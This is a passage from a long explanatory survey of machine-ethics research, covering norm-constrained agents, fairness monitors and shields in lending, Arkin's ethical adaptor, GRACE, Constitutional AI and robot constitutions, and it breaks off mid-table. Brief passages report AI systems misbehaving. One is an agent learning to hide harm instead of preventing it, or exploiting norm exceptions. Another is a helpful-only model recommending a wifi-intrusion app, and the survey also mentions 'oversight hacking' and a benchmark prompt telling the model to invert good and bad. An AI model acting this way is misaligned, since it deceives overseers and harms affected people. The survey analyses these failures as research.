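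Setting the budget is an ethical choice. With a budget of one, the agent killed an animal in about half of its games, which the method counts as success. The method was less reliable on a second norm, against cutting too much wood, where the agent exceeded a budget of one violation in 10% of games. With the adjusting penalty, it did so in 55%. Under every method, agents that fully complied with the norm against killing earned about 16% less reward than an unrestricted agent.

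### From game worlds to a hospital ward

All these results come from simulations in which a program can detect exactly when a violation has happened. Singh and colleagues count killings by comparing the game's records before and after each step. A ward has no such record of whether a patient felt pressured. A robot there would have to learn from sensor readings or human ratings, and it could learn to keep harm from being reported without preventing it.

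The amount of practice needed is another obstacle. Each Craftax agent trained for a billion steps, which would take about 1,900 years for a medicine robot that made one decision a minute. Even the taxi's two million steps would take almost four years, and the taxi chose at least 10% of its training actions at random, which nobody would allow with real tablets. The robot would have to train mostly in simulation, and somebody would have to program how the simulated patients react. If those patients never objected to a third reminder, the robot would not learn to avoid giving one.

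The failures in small test environments are more likely to recur in larger ones than the successes are. An agent that learns to obey three norms on a small grid may not learn to obey 300 in a hospital. But if an agent refuses to move because it puts avoiding violations first, or waits for an exception to a norm because waiting carries no penalty, the cause is how the designer combined norms and rewards, and that remains the same in a larger environment. A larger environment also has more exceptions to exploit, and the designers are less likely to notice when the agent exploits one.

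## Can a monitor keep decisions about people fair over time?

A robot that offers a tablet a fourth time breaks its norm with that one act. Unfair lending is harder to detect, because any single refusal may be justified and a pattern appears only over many decisions. Software that approves loans or screens job applicants also changes the people it will judge later. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. Future applicants therefore differ from those in the designers' test data, and a rule that was fair on that data can then do harm.

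### How an equal rule can lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed this with a simple model of a bank. A borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if she repays and falls by 150 if she defaults. If she repays with probability p, her expected change is 75p − 150(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 2/3. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it profits only when p is above 0.8. A bank that seeks only profit therefore lends to people whose scores will, on average, rise.

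The researchers then required the bank to lend to the same share of each of two groups, a standard called demographic parity. They simulated this with US credit scores from 2003, in a population that was 82% white and 18% black. Most of the profit came from white borrowers, so the bank kept lending to many of them and met the requirement by lowering the minimum score for black borrowers, so far that their average score fell. When a default cost the bank ten times the profit on a repaid loan, it lent more cautiously to everyone, and black borrowers' average score no longer fell.

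An alternative standard, equal opportunity, requires equal acceptance rates only among people who would repay. It did not lower the average score in either simulation, but the researchers prove that it can in other circumstances.

The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal doesn't change a person's score, so it leaves out what a family loses when it cannot borrow to move nearer to work. Results can also differ over several rounds. In simulations in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), demographic parity harmed the advantaged group at first but eventually left both groups better off. According to the paper, the best policy depends on the task and the starting conditions, so there is good reason to keep measuring after a rule takes effect.

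### How many decisions does a monitor need?

The simplest measure is the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. If a bank accepts 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B, the gap is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. Some of that gap may be chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the error in a rate measured from n independent decisions to

±√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

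except with probability α. For 95% confidence in the gap, α can be 0.025 for each group. That gives about ±0.15 per group and ±0.30 for the gap, so the true gap could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.45. The bank might even favour group B. A sharper calculation gives ±0.19, which still doesn't rule out a gap of zero. With 10,000 decisions per group, the simple bound shrinks to ±0.03, and the same measured gap would be clear evidence of a difference.

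These bounds are valid for a single check, made at a time chosen in advance. If an auditor checks 20 separate batches and each check has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 64%. A monitor that reports after every decision reuses most of its data, so its errors tend to occur together and the risk still grows, but more slowly. An auditor could therefore accuse a fair bank after an unlucky week, or an unfair bank could publish its figures on a day when they happen to look fair.

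A continuous monitor therefore needs a bound that holds at every check simultaneously. One way is to allow an error probability of 0.05/(t(t + 1)) at check number t, because these probabilities never add up to more than 0.05. If the monitor checks after each pair of decisions, one from each group, the simple bound widens to ±0.52 after 100 pairs and ±0.07 after 10,000. More refined methods can lose less precision, but some loss is unavoidable.

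### Monitors for fixed and changing populations

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) points out that most run-time monitors use finite automata, which cannot check statistical properties such as fairness. In *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues built monitors that keep counts instead. A monitor for a bank's lending observes, in sequence, each applicant's group, the bank's decision and, if the bank grants the loan, whether the applicant repays or defaults. The monitor estimates each probability from how often one event follows another, then combines the estimates into a measure such as the gap in acceptance rates between groups. After every event, it reports this measure with an error bound at a chosen confidence level.

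A second version starts from a prior belief about the probabilities. It reaches the true value faster if the belief is roughly right, but its guarantee depends on that belief, so a regulator would probably prefer the first version. In tests on lending and college admissions, both versions updated in less than a millisecond on average.

Neither version needs access to the bank's model, so an outside body could run one. That body would still need a complete record of applicants, since a bank could hide a gap by leaving out some refusals. The guarantee assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, so it does not cover a bank that retrains its software.

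In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption. Their monitor estimates the current difference between two groups' average credit scores while lending changes those scores. It relies on a "change function", which specifies how much each event moves a group's average. For example, if a repayment adds one point to a person's score and a default removes one, 30 repayments and 10 defaults in a group of 1,000 people raise the average by 0.02. The monitor can use this function to adjust older observations instead of discarding them.

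Somebody has to supply the change function, and it may be wrong. A recession could lower scores without any decision by the bank, and the monitor would miss the drop unless the function included it. People may also leave. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that serve non-native speakers badly. As those speakers give up, the training data contains fewer of them and the service gets worse. If the weakest applicants in one group stopped applying for loans, the acceptance gap could shrink without anyone being treated better. The researchers tested this monitor on simulated systems, so its performance with real borrowers is unknown.

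### Changing as few decisions as possible

A monitor only reports a gap. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) added a shield, like those used in reinforcement learning, that can overrule a classifier's decisions. For each applicant, the shield receives the group, the recommended decision and the cost of changing it. It must ensure that the gap is within a set limit after a fixed number of decisions, at the lowest expected cost.

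The shield's designer calculates its choices backwards from the end. A final result within the limit has no penalty, and one outside it has an infinite penalty. Reversing a recommendation also carries a penalty, so at each earlier step the shield compares keeping the recommendation with reversing it, given the applicants expected later. For demographic parity, it only needs to track the number of applicants and acceptances in each group.

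Suppose the shield must keep the gap between two groups' acceptance rates within 0.25 after ten applicants. After nine, it has accepted three of five from group A and one of four from group B. If the tenth comes from B, refusing her would make the gap 0.40, so the shield must accept her. If the tenth comes from A, accepting him would make it 0.42, so the shield must refuse him. In either case, the last applicant's merits don't affect the decision. A higher penalty for reversing confident recommendations would shift more of the changes to borderline applicants, but the experiments used a constant penalty.

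Tests of the shields used four public data sets: Adult (incomes), COMPAS (predicted reoffending), German Credit and Bank Marketing. The protected attributes included race, gender and age. Classifiers without a shield ended 44% of cases over the limit for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, while those with a shield ended none over it.

Equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more than demographic parity did. With a limit of 0.1, demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 9% in every case, and usually by less than 4%. Equal opportunity reduced it by about 8% to 20% in four of the seven combinations of data set and attribute, and by more than 50% in two. Cano and colleagues describe the loss as small in most cases, which is true of demographic parity but not of equal opportunity. Equal opportunity also requires the shield to learn afterwards who would have repaid. The data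 sets include this information, but a real bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Keeping each period fair does not necessarily keep the whole year fair:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 of 90 accepted | 1 of 10 accepted | 0 |
| February | 9 of 10 accepted | 81 of 90 accepted | 0 |
| Both months | 18 of 100 accepted | 82 of 100 accepted | 0.64 |

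A "dynamic" shield avoids this by recalculating its plan at the start of each period, using the totals so far. It stayed within the limit in every run. But it's debatable whether the bank in this table did anything wrong, since it treated both groups alike each month and most of group B happened to apply in the easier month. Choosing the period is therefore partly an ethical decision.

The shields also assume that applicants do not change in response to earlier decisions. If applicants do change, the guarantee about the gap still holds, but a shield can end up enforcing a policy that harms the group it is meant to protect. In Liu and colleagues' first simulation, a shield for demographic parity would have enforced the policy that lowered black borrowers' scores. The shields' developers suggest that their method could include such feedback, but leave that to future work.

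### Gentler corrections and slower drifts

*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) replaces abrupt corrections with random ones that become more likely as the gap grows. In its simplest example, two companies should each get half the advertising space on a website. If company A's share so far is μ, one possible shield replaces A's next advertisement with probability 4(μ − 0.5)² whenever μ is above 0.5. The shield therefore replaces 4% of A's advertisements at a share of 0.6 and 25% at a share of 0.75.

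The aim is to keep the measure within a tolerated range in the short term, with high probability, and bring it into a narrower range in the long term. The researchers compared their shield with two of the earlier ones on three data sets, using a tolerated gap of 0.15. These are the averages over 18 combinations of data, protected attribute and classifier:

| Shield | Gap after 500 decisions | Decisions changed |
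|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Same plan reused each period | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic shield | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shield achieved the smallest gap, but the dynamic shield met the 0.15 limit on average with about a quarter as many changes. Which is better depends on whether a gap smaller than 0.15 is worth the extra changes. Random correction spreads the burden more evenly than forcing the last decision, but a bank may struggle to justify a refusal that came from a random draw. If the classifier changes over time, the researchers can guarantee only that the measure eventually stays within a range, not that it reaches a chosen value.

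*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring tool designed for decisions about credit, jobs and criminal justice, because existing monitoring tools had serious shortcomings there. The paper connects such monitoring with the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires.

According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a commercial tool, recalculates bias measures for each scheduled window of live data and raises an alert when the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. This check can miss a gap that stays slightly above the limit. If the limit is 0.10 and the gap is 0.12 ± 0.03 every month, each interval overlaps the allowed range, so no alert is raised. The paper proposes a monitor that adds up small excesses across windows. In this example, it would add 0.02 a month and reach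 0.10 after five months.

### Which kind of fairness?

To use any of these tools, someone must choose a definition of fairness, and the definitions conflict. Imagine a bank that can predict repayment perfectly. In group A, 60 of 100 applicants would repay, and in group B, 30 of 100 would. If the bank lends to all of those who would repay and no one else, it satisfies equal opportunity, but the acceptance gap is 0.30. To accept 45 from each group, it would have to refuse 15 people in A who would repay and lend to 15 in B who would default. The conflict comes from the difference in repayment rates, so better prediction cannot remove it.

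Liu and colleagues also cite work by Kleinberg and others and by Chouldechova on a related conflict, between scores that mean the same thing in both groups and equal error rates. With the same 200 applicants, an imperfect bank might make these decisions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 50 | 25 |
| Accepted applicants who repay | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Repayers who get a loan | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
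| Defaulters who get a loan | 10 of 40 (25%) | 5 of 70 (7%) |

Accepted applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups, and people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in either group. But people who would default are much more likely to get one if they belong to A. With these repayment rates, the first two percentages determine the third.

Critics can object that a small gap in acceptance rates does not make decisions just. A bank could equalise its rates by refusing reliable applicants from group B and lending to unreliable ones instead. Equal acceptance rates also may not account for why repayment rates differ. If past discrimination left one group poorer, some people will see equal lending as a partial remedy, while others will object that it gives people debts they cannot repay. Liu and colleagues note that separate thresholds for each group may face legal challenges,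 and a shield that reverses a decision partly because of an applicant's group seems open to the same challenge.

A monitor makes the chosen fairness standard open to inspection. Its specification defines which groups it compares, what it counts, over what period and how large a gap it allows, so an organisation representing borrowers can dispute any of these choices. This is a good argument for monitors but a weaker one for shields, which start changing people's outcomes before the dispute is settled.

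A monitor can also track several measures at once, including the outcome the standard was meant to improve. If a bank's acceptance gap stays near zero while the difference in average credit scores widens, its lending rule may be contributing to that widening. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the loans that most improve the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting the loss of profit. This requires accurately predicting how loans affect borrowers, and the monitor's records of repayments and defaults could help test those predictions.

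## How does a system find out that its ethical rules are wrong?

A bank that monitors only the gap between two groups' acceptance rates will never discover that its lending rule is lowering borrowers' credit scores. Every enforcement loop has the same limitation, because when a system meets a wrong target, the error is zero and the loop makes no correction.

The dizzy patient's robot was in this position, with no violations in its log. A revision loop needs information that doesn't come from the rules, such as observed harm, a complaint or what people actually choose. It also needs somebody with authority to decide that this information counts against the rule. Researchers have proposed at least four designs, which differ in what information they use and who decides.

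### Guilt as a running total

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a component that restricts an armed robot after it has done unexpected harm. The component works alongside Arkin's ethical governor, which estimates the damage before each strike. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) explains the method in more detail.

After a strike, the robot assesses the damage from its own sensors and from reports by commanders on the ground. The adaptor adds "guilt" if, for any type of damage i,

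dᵢ − d̂ᵢ > tᵢ

Here d is the observed damage, d̂ is the governor's estimate and t is a tolerance. Criticism from operators also adds guilt. The word is only a name for a number, and Arkin and colleagues don't claim that the robot feels anything. They adapted the formula from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty:

Guilt = a(β − θ), where β = Σ σₖβₖ + τ

The βₖ are amounts of four kinds of harm, the σₖ are their weights, τ is the operator's input and θ is a threshold for the robot. The factor a is smaller for more important missions. The robot adds the result to a running total, which cannot fall during the mission unless the operator overrides it.

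Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest. When the robot's total guilt passes a threshold, it can no longer use weapons of that class for the rest of the mission. At maximum guilt, it can't use any weapons, but it can still do reconnaissance.

In the simulation, an unmanned helicopter armed with guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun patrolled two zones. The maximum was 100, and a was 0.75 because the mission was of medium importance. The helicopter predicted no civilian harm and dropped a bomb, but the bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a nearby building.

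| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond the permitted level | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Damage to buildings beyond the permitted level | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The amounts of 1 in the last two rows measure how far off the estimate was. The points add up to 77, and 0.75 × 77 = 57.75, which was enough to disable the bombs. The robot attacked its second target with a missile, more civilians died unexpectedly, and the total reached the maximum.

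Arkin and colleagues chose all these numbers arbitrarily and present the simulation only as a proof of concept. The program withdrew the weapons as designed, but withdrawing the bombs did not prevent the next unexpected deaths. The program also did not change the damage estimator, which had now been wrong twice.

The weights also limit what the adaptor can detect. Of the 77 points, 75 come from the underestimates and only 2 from the deaths themselves. If the governor had predicted the same two deaths and accepted them, the strike would have added at most 1.5 points after scaling. The robot could have carried out 66 such strikes, killing 132 people, without reaching the maximum. The adaptor therefore detects wrong predictions much better than wrong rules. If a rule permits too many civilian deaths, guilt stays low as long as the deaths match the forecast.

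The factor a weakens the signal further. The governor already accepts more damage when the target is important, and the factor then reduces the guilt for exceeding that limit when the mission is important. The same strike would add 77 points of guilt on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance.

Only the design's post-mission review could change the rules, and it might add new prohibitions to the governor. Arkin and colleagues had not implemented this review. Without it, the robot does less, but its rules stay the same.

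In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to extend the approach to emotions such as compassion and to robots that care for children or older people. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a later project on robots that must reconcile the different answers ethical frameworks give. In care work, however, taking abilities away from a robot is not a safe default, because a robot that stopped offering tablets after upsetting a patient would leave her untreated.

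### A correction with a reason attached

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a design that changes the rules themselves. GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, divides the work among three modules:

- The **moral module** uses a ranked set of reasons to derive which types of action are permitted, for example "protect this information".
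- The **decision-making module** contains the original AI agent, which chooses a specific action of a permitted type.
- The **guard** blocks the action if it does not belong to a permitted type.

A moral adviser sits outside the system and may be a person, a committee or another system of norms. When the adviser sees a violation, it returns the action, the type of action expected instead, and the reason. If there is no violation, it returns nothing.

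The paper's example is TherapAI, a hypothetical therapy assistant based on a language model, though Jahn and colleagues stress that they are not endorsing the hasty use of AI in psychotherapy. TherapAI starts with two reasons, one to protect private information and a higher-ranked one to follow a patient's expressed wishes.

A depressed patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. One correction then works as follows:

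1. The moral module classifies his location as private. He has expressed no wish, so the only type of action it permits is protecting the location.
2. The decision-making module cannot send help without disclosing the location, so it does nothing.
3. The guard confirms that doing nothing discloses nothing, and lets this pass.
4. The adviser objects. The action was doing nothing, the expected action was reporting the risk of harm, and the reason is that the harm was foreseeable.
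5. The moral module works out where the fault lay. Reporting was not among the permitted types, so the other two modules did what they should have done, and the set of reasons has to change.
6. The moral module adds a third reason, that TherapAI should report foreseeable harm. It ranks this above every reason that applied in the case, which here means only privacy.

The fifth step distinguishes a bad rule from a good rule that was badly enforced, which an enforcer cannot do by itself. The adviser's reason is also useful, because a verdict of "wrong" alone would leave it unclear whether TherapAI should report every patient who mentions a park.

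The message might also ask TherapAI not to intervene. Reporting outranks privacy, but nobody has ranked reporting against the patient's wishes, because the first message expressed none. GRACE therefore permits either reporting the risk or respecting the wish, and leaves the choice to the original agent, which may consider its therapeutic goal and how likely the patient is to hurt himself. In the example, the agent decides to call for help, and the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

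The moral module reasonably makes no assumption about how the adviser would rank two reasons. But a suicidal person may well ask others not to interfere, so the correction does not cover a foreseeable case. It also leaves a moral decision to the module that GRACE was supposed to relieve of such decisions. If the agent respects the wish, the adviser can object again, but by then the patient may be dead. It would be safer for the adviser to work through invented conversations before any patient uses the system.

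This kind of correction cannot fix a failure to detect danger. If a patient writes "you won't have to worry about me after tonight" and the moral module does not classify this as foreseeable harm, the third reason never applies. The adviser could only supply a reason that GRACE already has.

So far the example exists only on paper. Lisa Dargasz, a co-author of the paper, has written two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues write that these demonstrate feasibility, but report no results from them. They are building a full version and plan to evaluate it empirically. The evaluation will cover any loss of performance, the extra computing required, how reliably the agent behaves and, most important for a revision loop, how well the system can use advice from real people.

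*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes an earlier version, in which a moral judge's corrections improve a shield around a reinforcement-learning agent. The judge can be a program, as in one example from *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. An agent corrected by such a program can learn its rules, but nobody can conclude from this whether those rules are right.

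### When the user is the authority

GRACE treats the adviser as right whenever the adviser and the system disagree. *Values@Runtime* (Bennaceur, Hassett and colleagues, 2023) uses a MAPE-K loop to compare a user's stated values with her choices, and leaves open which should change when they conflict. The framework therefore examines a person's behaviour rather than a machine's.

One example is a shopping app for food. A value such as sustainability is too vague to check, so the user breaks it down into attributes and sets her own limits. One person may accept food that has travelled at most 500 miles, another 12,000. The app covers sustainability, culture and social good. For culture, it checks whether a product contains ingredients outside the user's diet. For the other two, the user rates the importance of attributes such as organic farming or fair trade on a ten-point scale, and the app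 calculates a weighted average. She can also make an attribute compulsory. The app then searches for products that fit her values better.

Suppose a user sets a limit of 1,500 miles but keeps buying strawberries from 3,000 miles away. The app points out the mismatch and suggests alternatives. She can ignore it, buy something else or change the limit, and any of these may be sensible. Local strawberries may cost too much, or she may care less about distance than she thought. Her standard may also lack an exception. Bennaceur and colleagues mention a vegan who eats vegetarian food when out with friends. In a SLEEC rule, this exception would be an "unless" clause.

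Raising the limit to 3,000 miles removes the mismatch just as effectively as buying local strawberries. The user may have learned something about her values or found an excuse, and the app has no way to distinguish these cases. A shrinking gap between standard and behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a revision loop is working. A care home could likewise reduce its robot's violations by allowing five offers instead of three.

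Bennaceur and colleagues built the app partly to work out what the framework needed, and they present it as a proof of concept. They report no study with users, so there is no evidence yet that it changes what people buy or helps them understand their values. It is also fairly easy to decide who should have authority over the app's rules, because a person's shopping is largely her own business. A medicine robot's rules affect patients, nurses and relatives, who may want different things.

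### Negotiating within the law

Autili and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate while it operates. In their monitoring drone example, conservation agencies, residents and the operator would settle questions of soft ethics through negotiation, while the legal limits stayed fixed.

Most research on automated negotiation concerns prices, where each side can value an outcome in money. Privacy and wildlife have no common unit, and Autili and colleagues want to avoid combining them into a single score. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly argues that negotiating conflicts between values requires representing those values explicitly.

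An invented example shows the advantage of keeping them separate. The conservation agency wants 14 flights a week and the residents want 4. If they negotiate only about the number, every flight one side gains is a loss to the other, and they might settle on 9. But if the residents mostly object to cameras above their gardens and the agency mostly needs pictures of nests, both might prefer 12 flights on a route that avoids the houses.

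In their research agenda, Autili and colleagues ask how such negotiations could reach a result without slowing the system down too much, and how auditors could trace a decision back to the preferences behind it. They also treat the procedure itself as an ethical matter, since somebody has to decide who takes part, what each party learns about the others, and who speaks for people who are affected but absent. They plan simulations, case studies and user studies.

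### Loud, false and contradictory feedback

The four designs give authority to different people, and none of them yet includes a working check on whether a revision was an improvement:

| Design | What triggers a change | Who has authority | What changes | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical adaptor | Damage above the estimate, or criticism | Designers and operators | The weapons available | A review, not yet implemented |
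| GRACE | An adviser's objection | The adviser | The reasons and their ranking | The guard enforces the new ranking |
| Values@Runtime | Choices that don't match stated values | The user | Her choices or her stated values | The app monitors later choices |
| Negotiation | New preferences or circumstances | The parties, within the law | The balance between values | Auditable records, as a research goal |

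Feedback can skew the rules towards whoever complains most. GRACE learns only from objections, so a relative who objects every day could reshape a care robot's ranking, while a patient who dislikes the robot's behaviour but says nothing would have no influence. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons GRACE learns depend on the quality of the feedback. They allow a committee to act as adviser but do not specify how it should settle disagreements. In the ethical adaptor, operators and other friendly personnel can increase the robot's guilt value by criticising it. The civilians below the robot have no way to do this, and the calculation includes them only as damage.

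How a system combines opinions affects how much people can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the agency wants 14 flights, the operator 10 and the residents 4. The average is about 9.3, and the residents could lower it to 8 by claiming to want none. The middle value is 10, and the residents can't lower it however much they exaggerate. But if the agency brings in two allied groups that also want 14, the middle value of the five becomes 14. A method that resists exaggeration therefore still needs a fair way to decide who takes part, which Autili and colleagues do not settle.

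People can also supply false feedback. The ethical adaptor partly protects against this, because feedback can only make the robot less destructive unless an operator overrides it. An enemy who faked reports of civilian deaths could disarm the robot but could not make it more violent. Troops who concealed real deaths, however, could keep it armed. A therapy assistant has no equally safe way to err, since false alarms send emergency services to people who don't need them and missed emergencies can be fatal.

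Jahn and colleagues list "oversight hacking" among the problems that GRACE's separate modules would let researchers test, but they do not propose a defence. In Values@Runtime, the user makes the final decision, but a supplier that mislabels its products could still mislead her. Autili and colleagues leave manipulation as an open question.

Honest advisers may still give contradictory corrections. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* says that after a correction, the agent's reasoning will agree with it whenever the same morally relevant facts recur. It then considers a judge who first teaches the agent to prioritise rescuing people from the water over not pushing others off a bridge, and later teaches the reverse. No single ranking can satisfy both corrections, and if the latest one always takes precedence, the agent's rules depend on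 the order in which it was corrected.

Three corrections can also contradict one another even when no two of them conflict. Suppose one adviser ranks patients' wishes above privacy, a second ranks reporting harm above patients' wishes, and a third ranks privacy above reporting harm. Any two of these rankings are compatible, but all three form a circle, which GRACE's ranking cannot contain. Jahn and colleagues describe no procedure for handling this. The moral module could at least store the case behind each correction, so that the advisers could see where they disagree and perhaps find that one of them had only trivial harms in mind.

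### What happens to the proofs

A proof covers a particular set of rules, so each revision may invalidate it. Before the correction, a model checker might have proved that TherapAI never discloses a patient's location unless he asks it to. The correction was meant to allow disclosure without his request, so this guarantee no longer holds. Patients who relied on the old promise of confidentiality should hear about the change.

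If a revision only removes options, every proof that something bad never happens still holds, provided the proof covered everything the system was allowed to do. It must cover everything because a system that loses its first choice will turn to its second. When the simulated helicopter could no longer use its bombs, it used missiles, so a proof about bombing alone would not have applied.

Proofs that something good will happen are easier to invalidate. For example, a medicine robot that is no longer allowed to enter the corridor at night might not reach the nurse in time. The care home's new exception for dizzy patients adds both a restriction and a call to the nurse, and the call could conflict with a rule against disturbing her.

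Engineers who add a rule can reuse some of their earlier checks. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and adding one more rule creates 20 new pairs to check, while the results for the original 190 still hold. Finding a conflict among three or more rules may still require checking the whole set. In SLEEC@run.time, developers can replace the rules while the robot is working, so a new rule could take effect before anyone has done either check.

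Other proofs remain valid when the rules are corrected because they don't depend on the rules' content. For GRACE, a useful proof would show that the guard only lets through actions of the currently permitted types, whatever those types are. This would guarantee only that actions conform to the permitted types. Jahn and colleagues hope to generate the guard's checks automatically from those types, but leave this to future work.

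The legal limit in Autili and colleagues' proposal could serve a similar purpose. If a fixed filter rejected every negotiated flight plan that broke the airspace rules, a proof about the filter would remain valid after each new agreement until the law changed. The negotiated part would still need other evidence, and Autili and colleagues ask what kind auditors should require.

An easier check, which none of these papers describes, is to replay old cases under the new rules. The care home could run last month's refusals through the revised norm and show a nurse every case where the robot would now act differently. If the exception for dizzy patients also summoned her whenever a patient said he was sick of tablets, she would find out before the revised norm went into use. This works only if the log includes what patients said, but the robot's original norms required it only to count refusals.

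## Do written principles steer language models and the robots they control?

The care home's exception for dizzy patients works only if the robot recognises "it made my head spin" as a report of illness. Language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can usually do this. They can also read a norm in plain English, so nobody has to turn "respect the patient's wishes" into conditions and deadlines first. Developers can use written principles to train a model, or have a model check a running system's actions against them.

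### A model that marks its own answers

Developers often train language models on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a "preference model" learns to predict their choices, and its scores become the reward in reinforcement learning. This takes tens of thousands of comparisons, too many for anyone to read and summarise what they teach the model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic kept the human ratings of helpfulness but replaced the ratings of harm with a model's own judgements. A short list of written principles, which they called a constitution, guided those judgements.

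The process starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will assist with almost anything. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and it writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. They ran four rounds of criticism and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. They then trained a fresh model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

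In the second stage, this new model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model compares them in a multiple-choice question based on a principle, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigns to the answers, for example 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, become training data for the preference model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual.

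Unlike a plain yes-or-no prohibition, these probabilities give the loop an error that varies in size, but that size reflects the judging model's confidence, not how much harm an answer would do. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the trained model's answers became more extreme. The researchers got better results by keeping the probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, so they partly set the strength of the correction by hand.

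Paid online workers then held conversations, choosing between two models' answers at each turn. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the constitutional models less harmful than models trained on human ratings of harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers told these workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that avoided the question. The workers who gave the older ratings had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that those ratings probably rewarded evasion. Unlike most of the robot studies, this one had people interact with both versions. The result still falls short of level 4 because they were hired testers, not people who relied on the model's advice.

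The list's own contribution is less clear. The number of principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores, perhaps because many of the 16 are much the same. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were still generally less harmful. In large models, skipping the criticism made little difference, so a criticism isn't a reliable explanation of why an answer changed.

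There is some evidence that the wording of the principles matters. With too much training, the model became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to provocative prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. This seemed to help, but they judged the improvement by reading samples, not by measurement. They chose the principles ad hoc and recommend that a wider group of stakeholders refine them.

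In 2026, OpenAI described the changes it made to align its model GPT-6 Astra, which ranged from the initial training data to the grading of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Because so many stages changed, a better test score cannot be credited to written principles alone.

### Rules from imagined accidents

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to robots in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They use "semantic safety" to mean common-sense limits that depend on what things are, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Nobody can list all such limits by hand, so they had models generate them.

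The process started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then generated several contexts for the new picture. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler. For each context, the model wrote good and bad instructions, along with rules to prevent the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." A merging step then built a constitution from these rules, leaving out any that were redundant or created an ethical conflict.

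The researchers also used injury reports from about 100 US hospitals, but only to write questions. The rules in their robot constitutions came entirely from the pictures.

They also automated the amendment of rules. A model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, writes an amendment, and repeats the process. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amendment lets the robot minimise harm instead. People who write SLEEC rules do much the same when they add an "unless" clause, but here the counterexamples come from a model rather than from patients or experts. The process therefore won't amend a rule for a situation the model never generates, such as a patient refusing a tablet because yesterday's made her dizzy.

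Generated rules can also be odd. One requires adult supervision before the robot touches a door handle, which might suit some clinics but would make the robot nearly useless elsewhere. Sermanet and colleagues therefore want people to review and edit every constitution before use.

### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

The researchers tested the constitutions on their own benchmark, ASIMOV, which is unrelated to the programme of the same name at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and gives an instruction. The model has to decide whether the instruction is undesirable or, if it has been given a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. Human voters supplied the correct answers for 1,140 of the 2,273 test instructions, and a constitution's score is its rate of agreement with those answers.

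The researchers tested each constitution with two prompts. The normal prompt asks the question directly. The adversarial prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to follow its constitution strictly if it has one. These results are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal prompt | Adversarial prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
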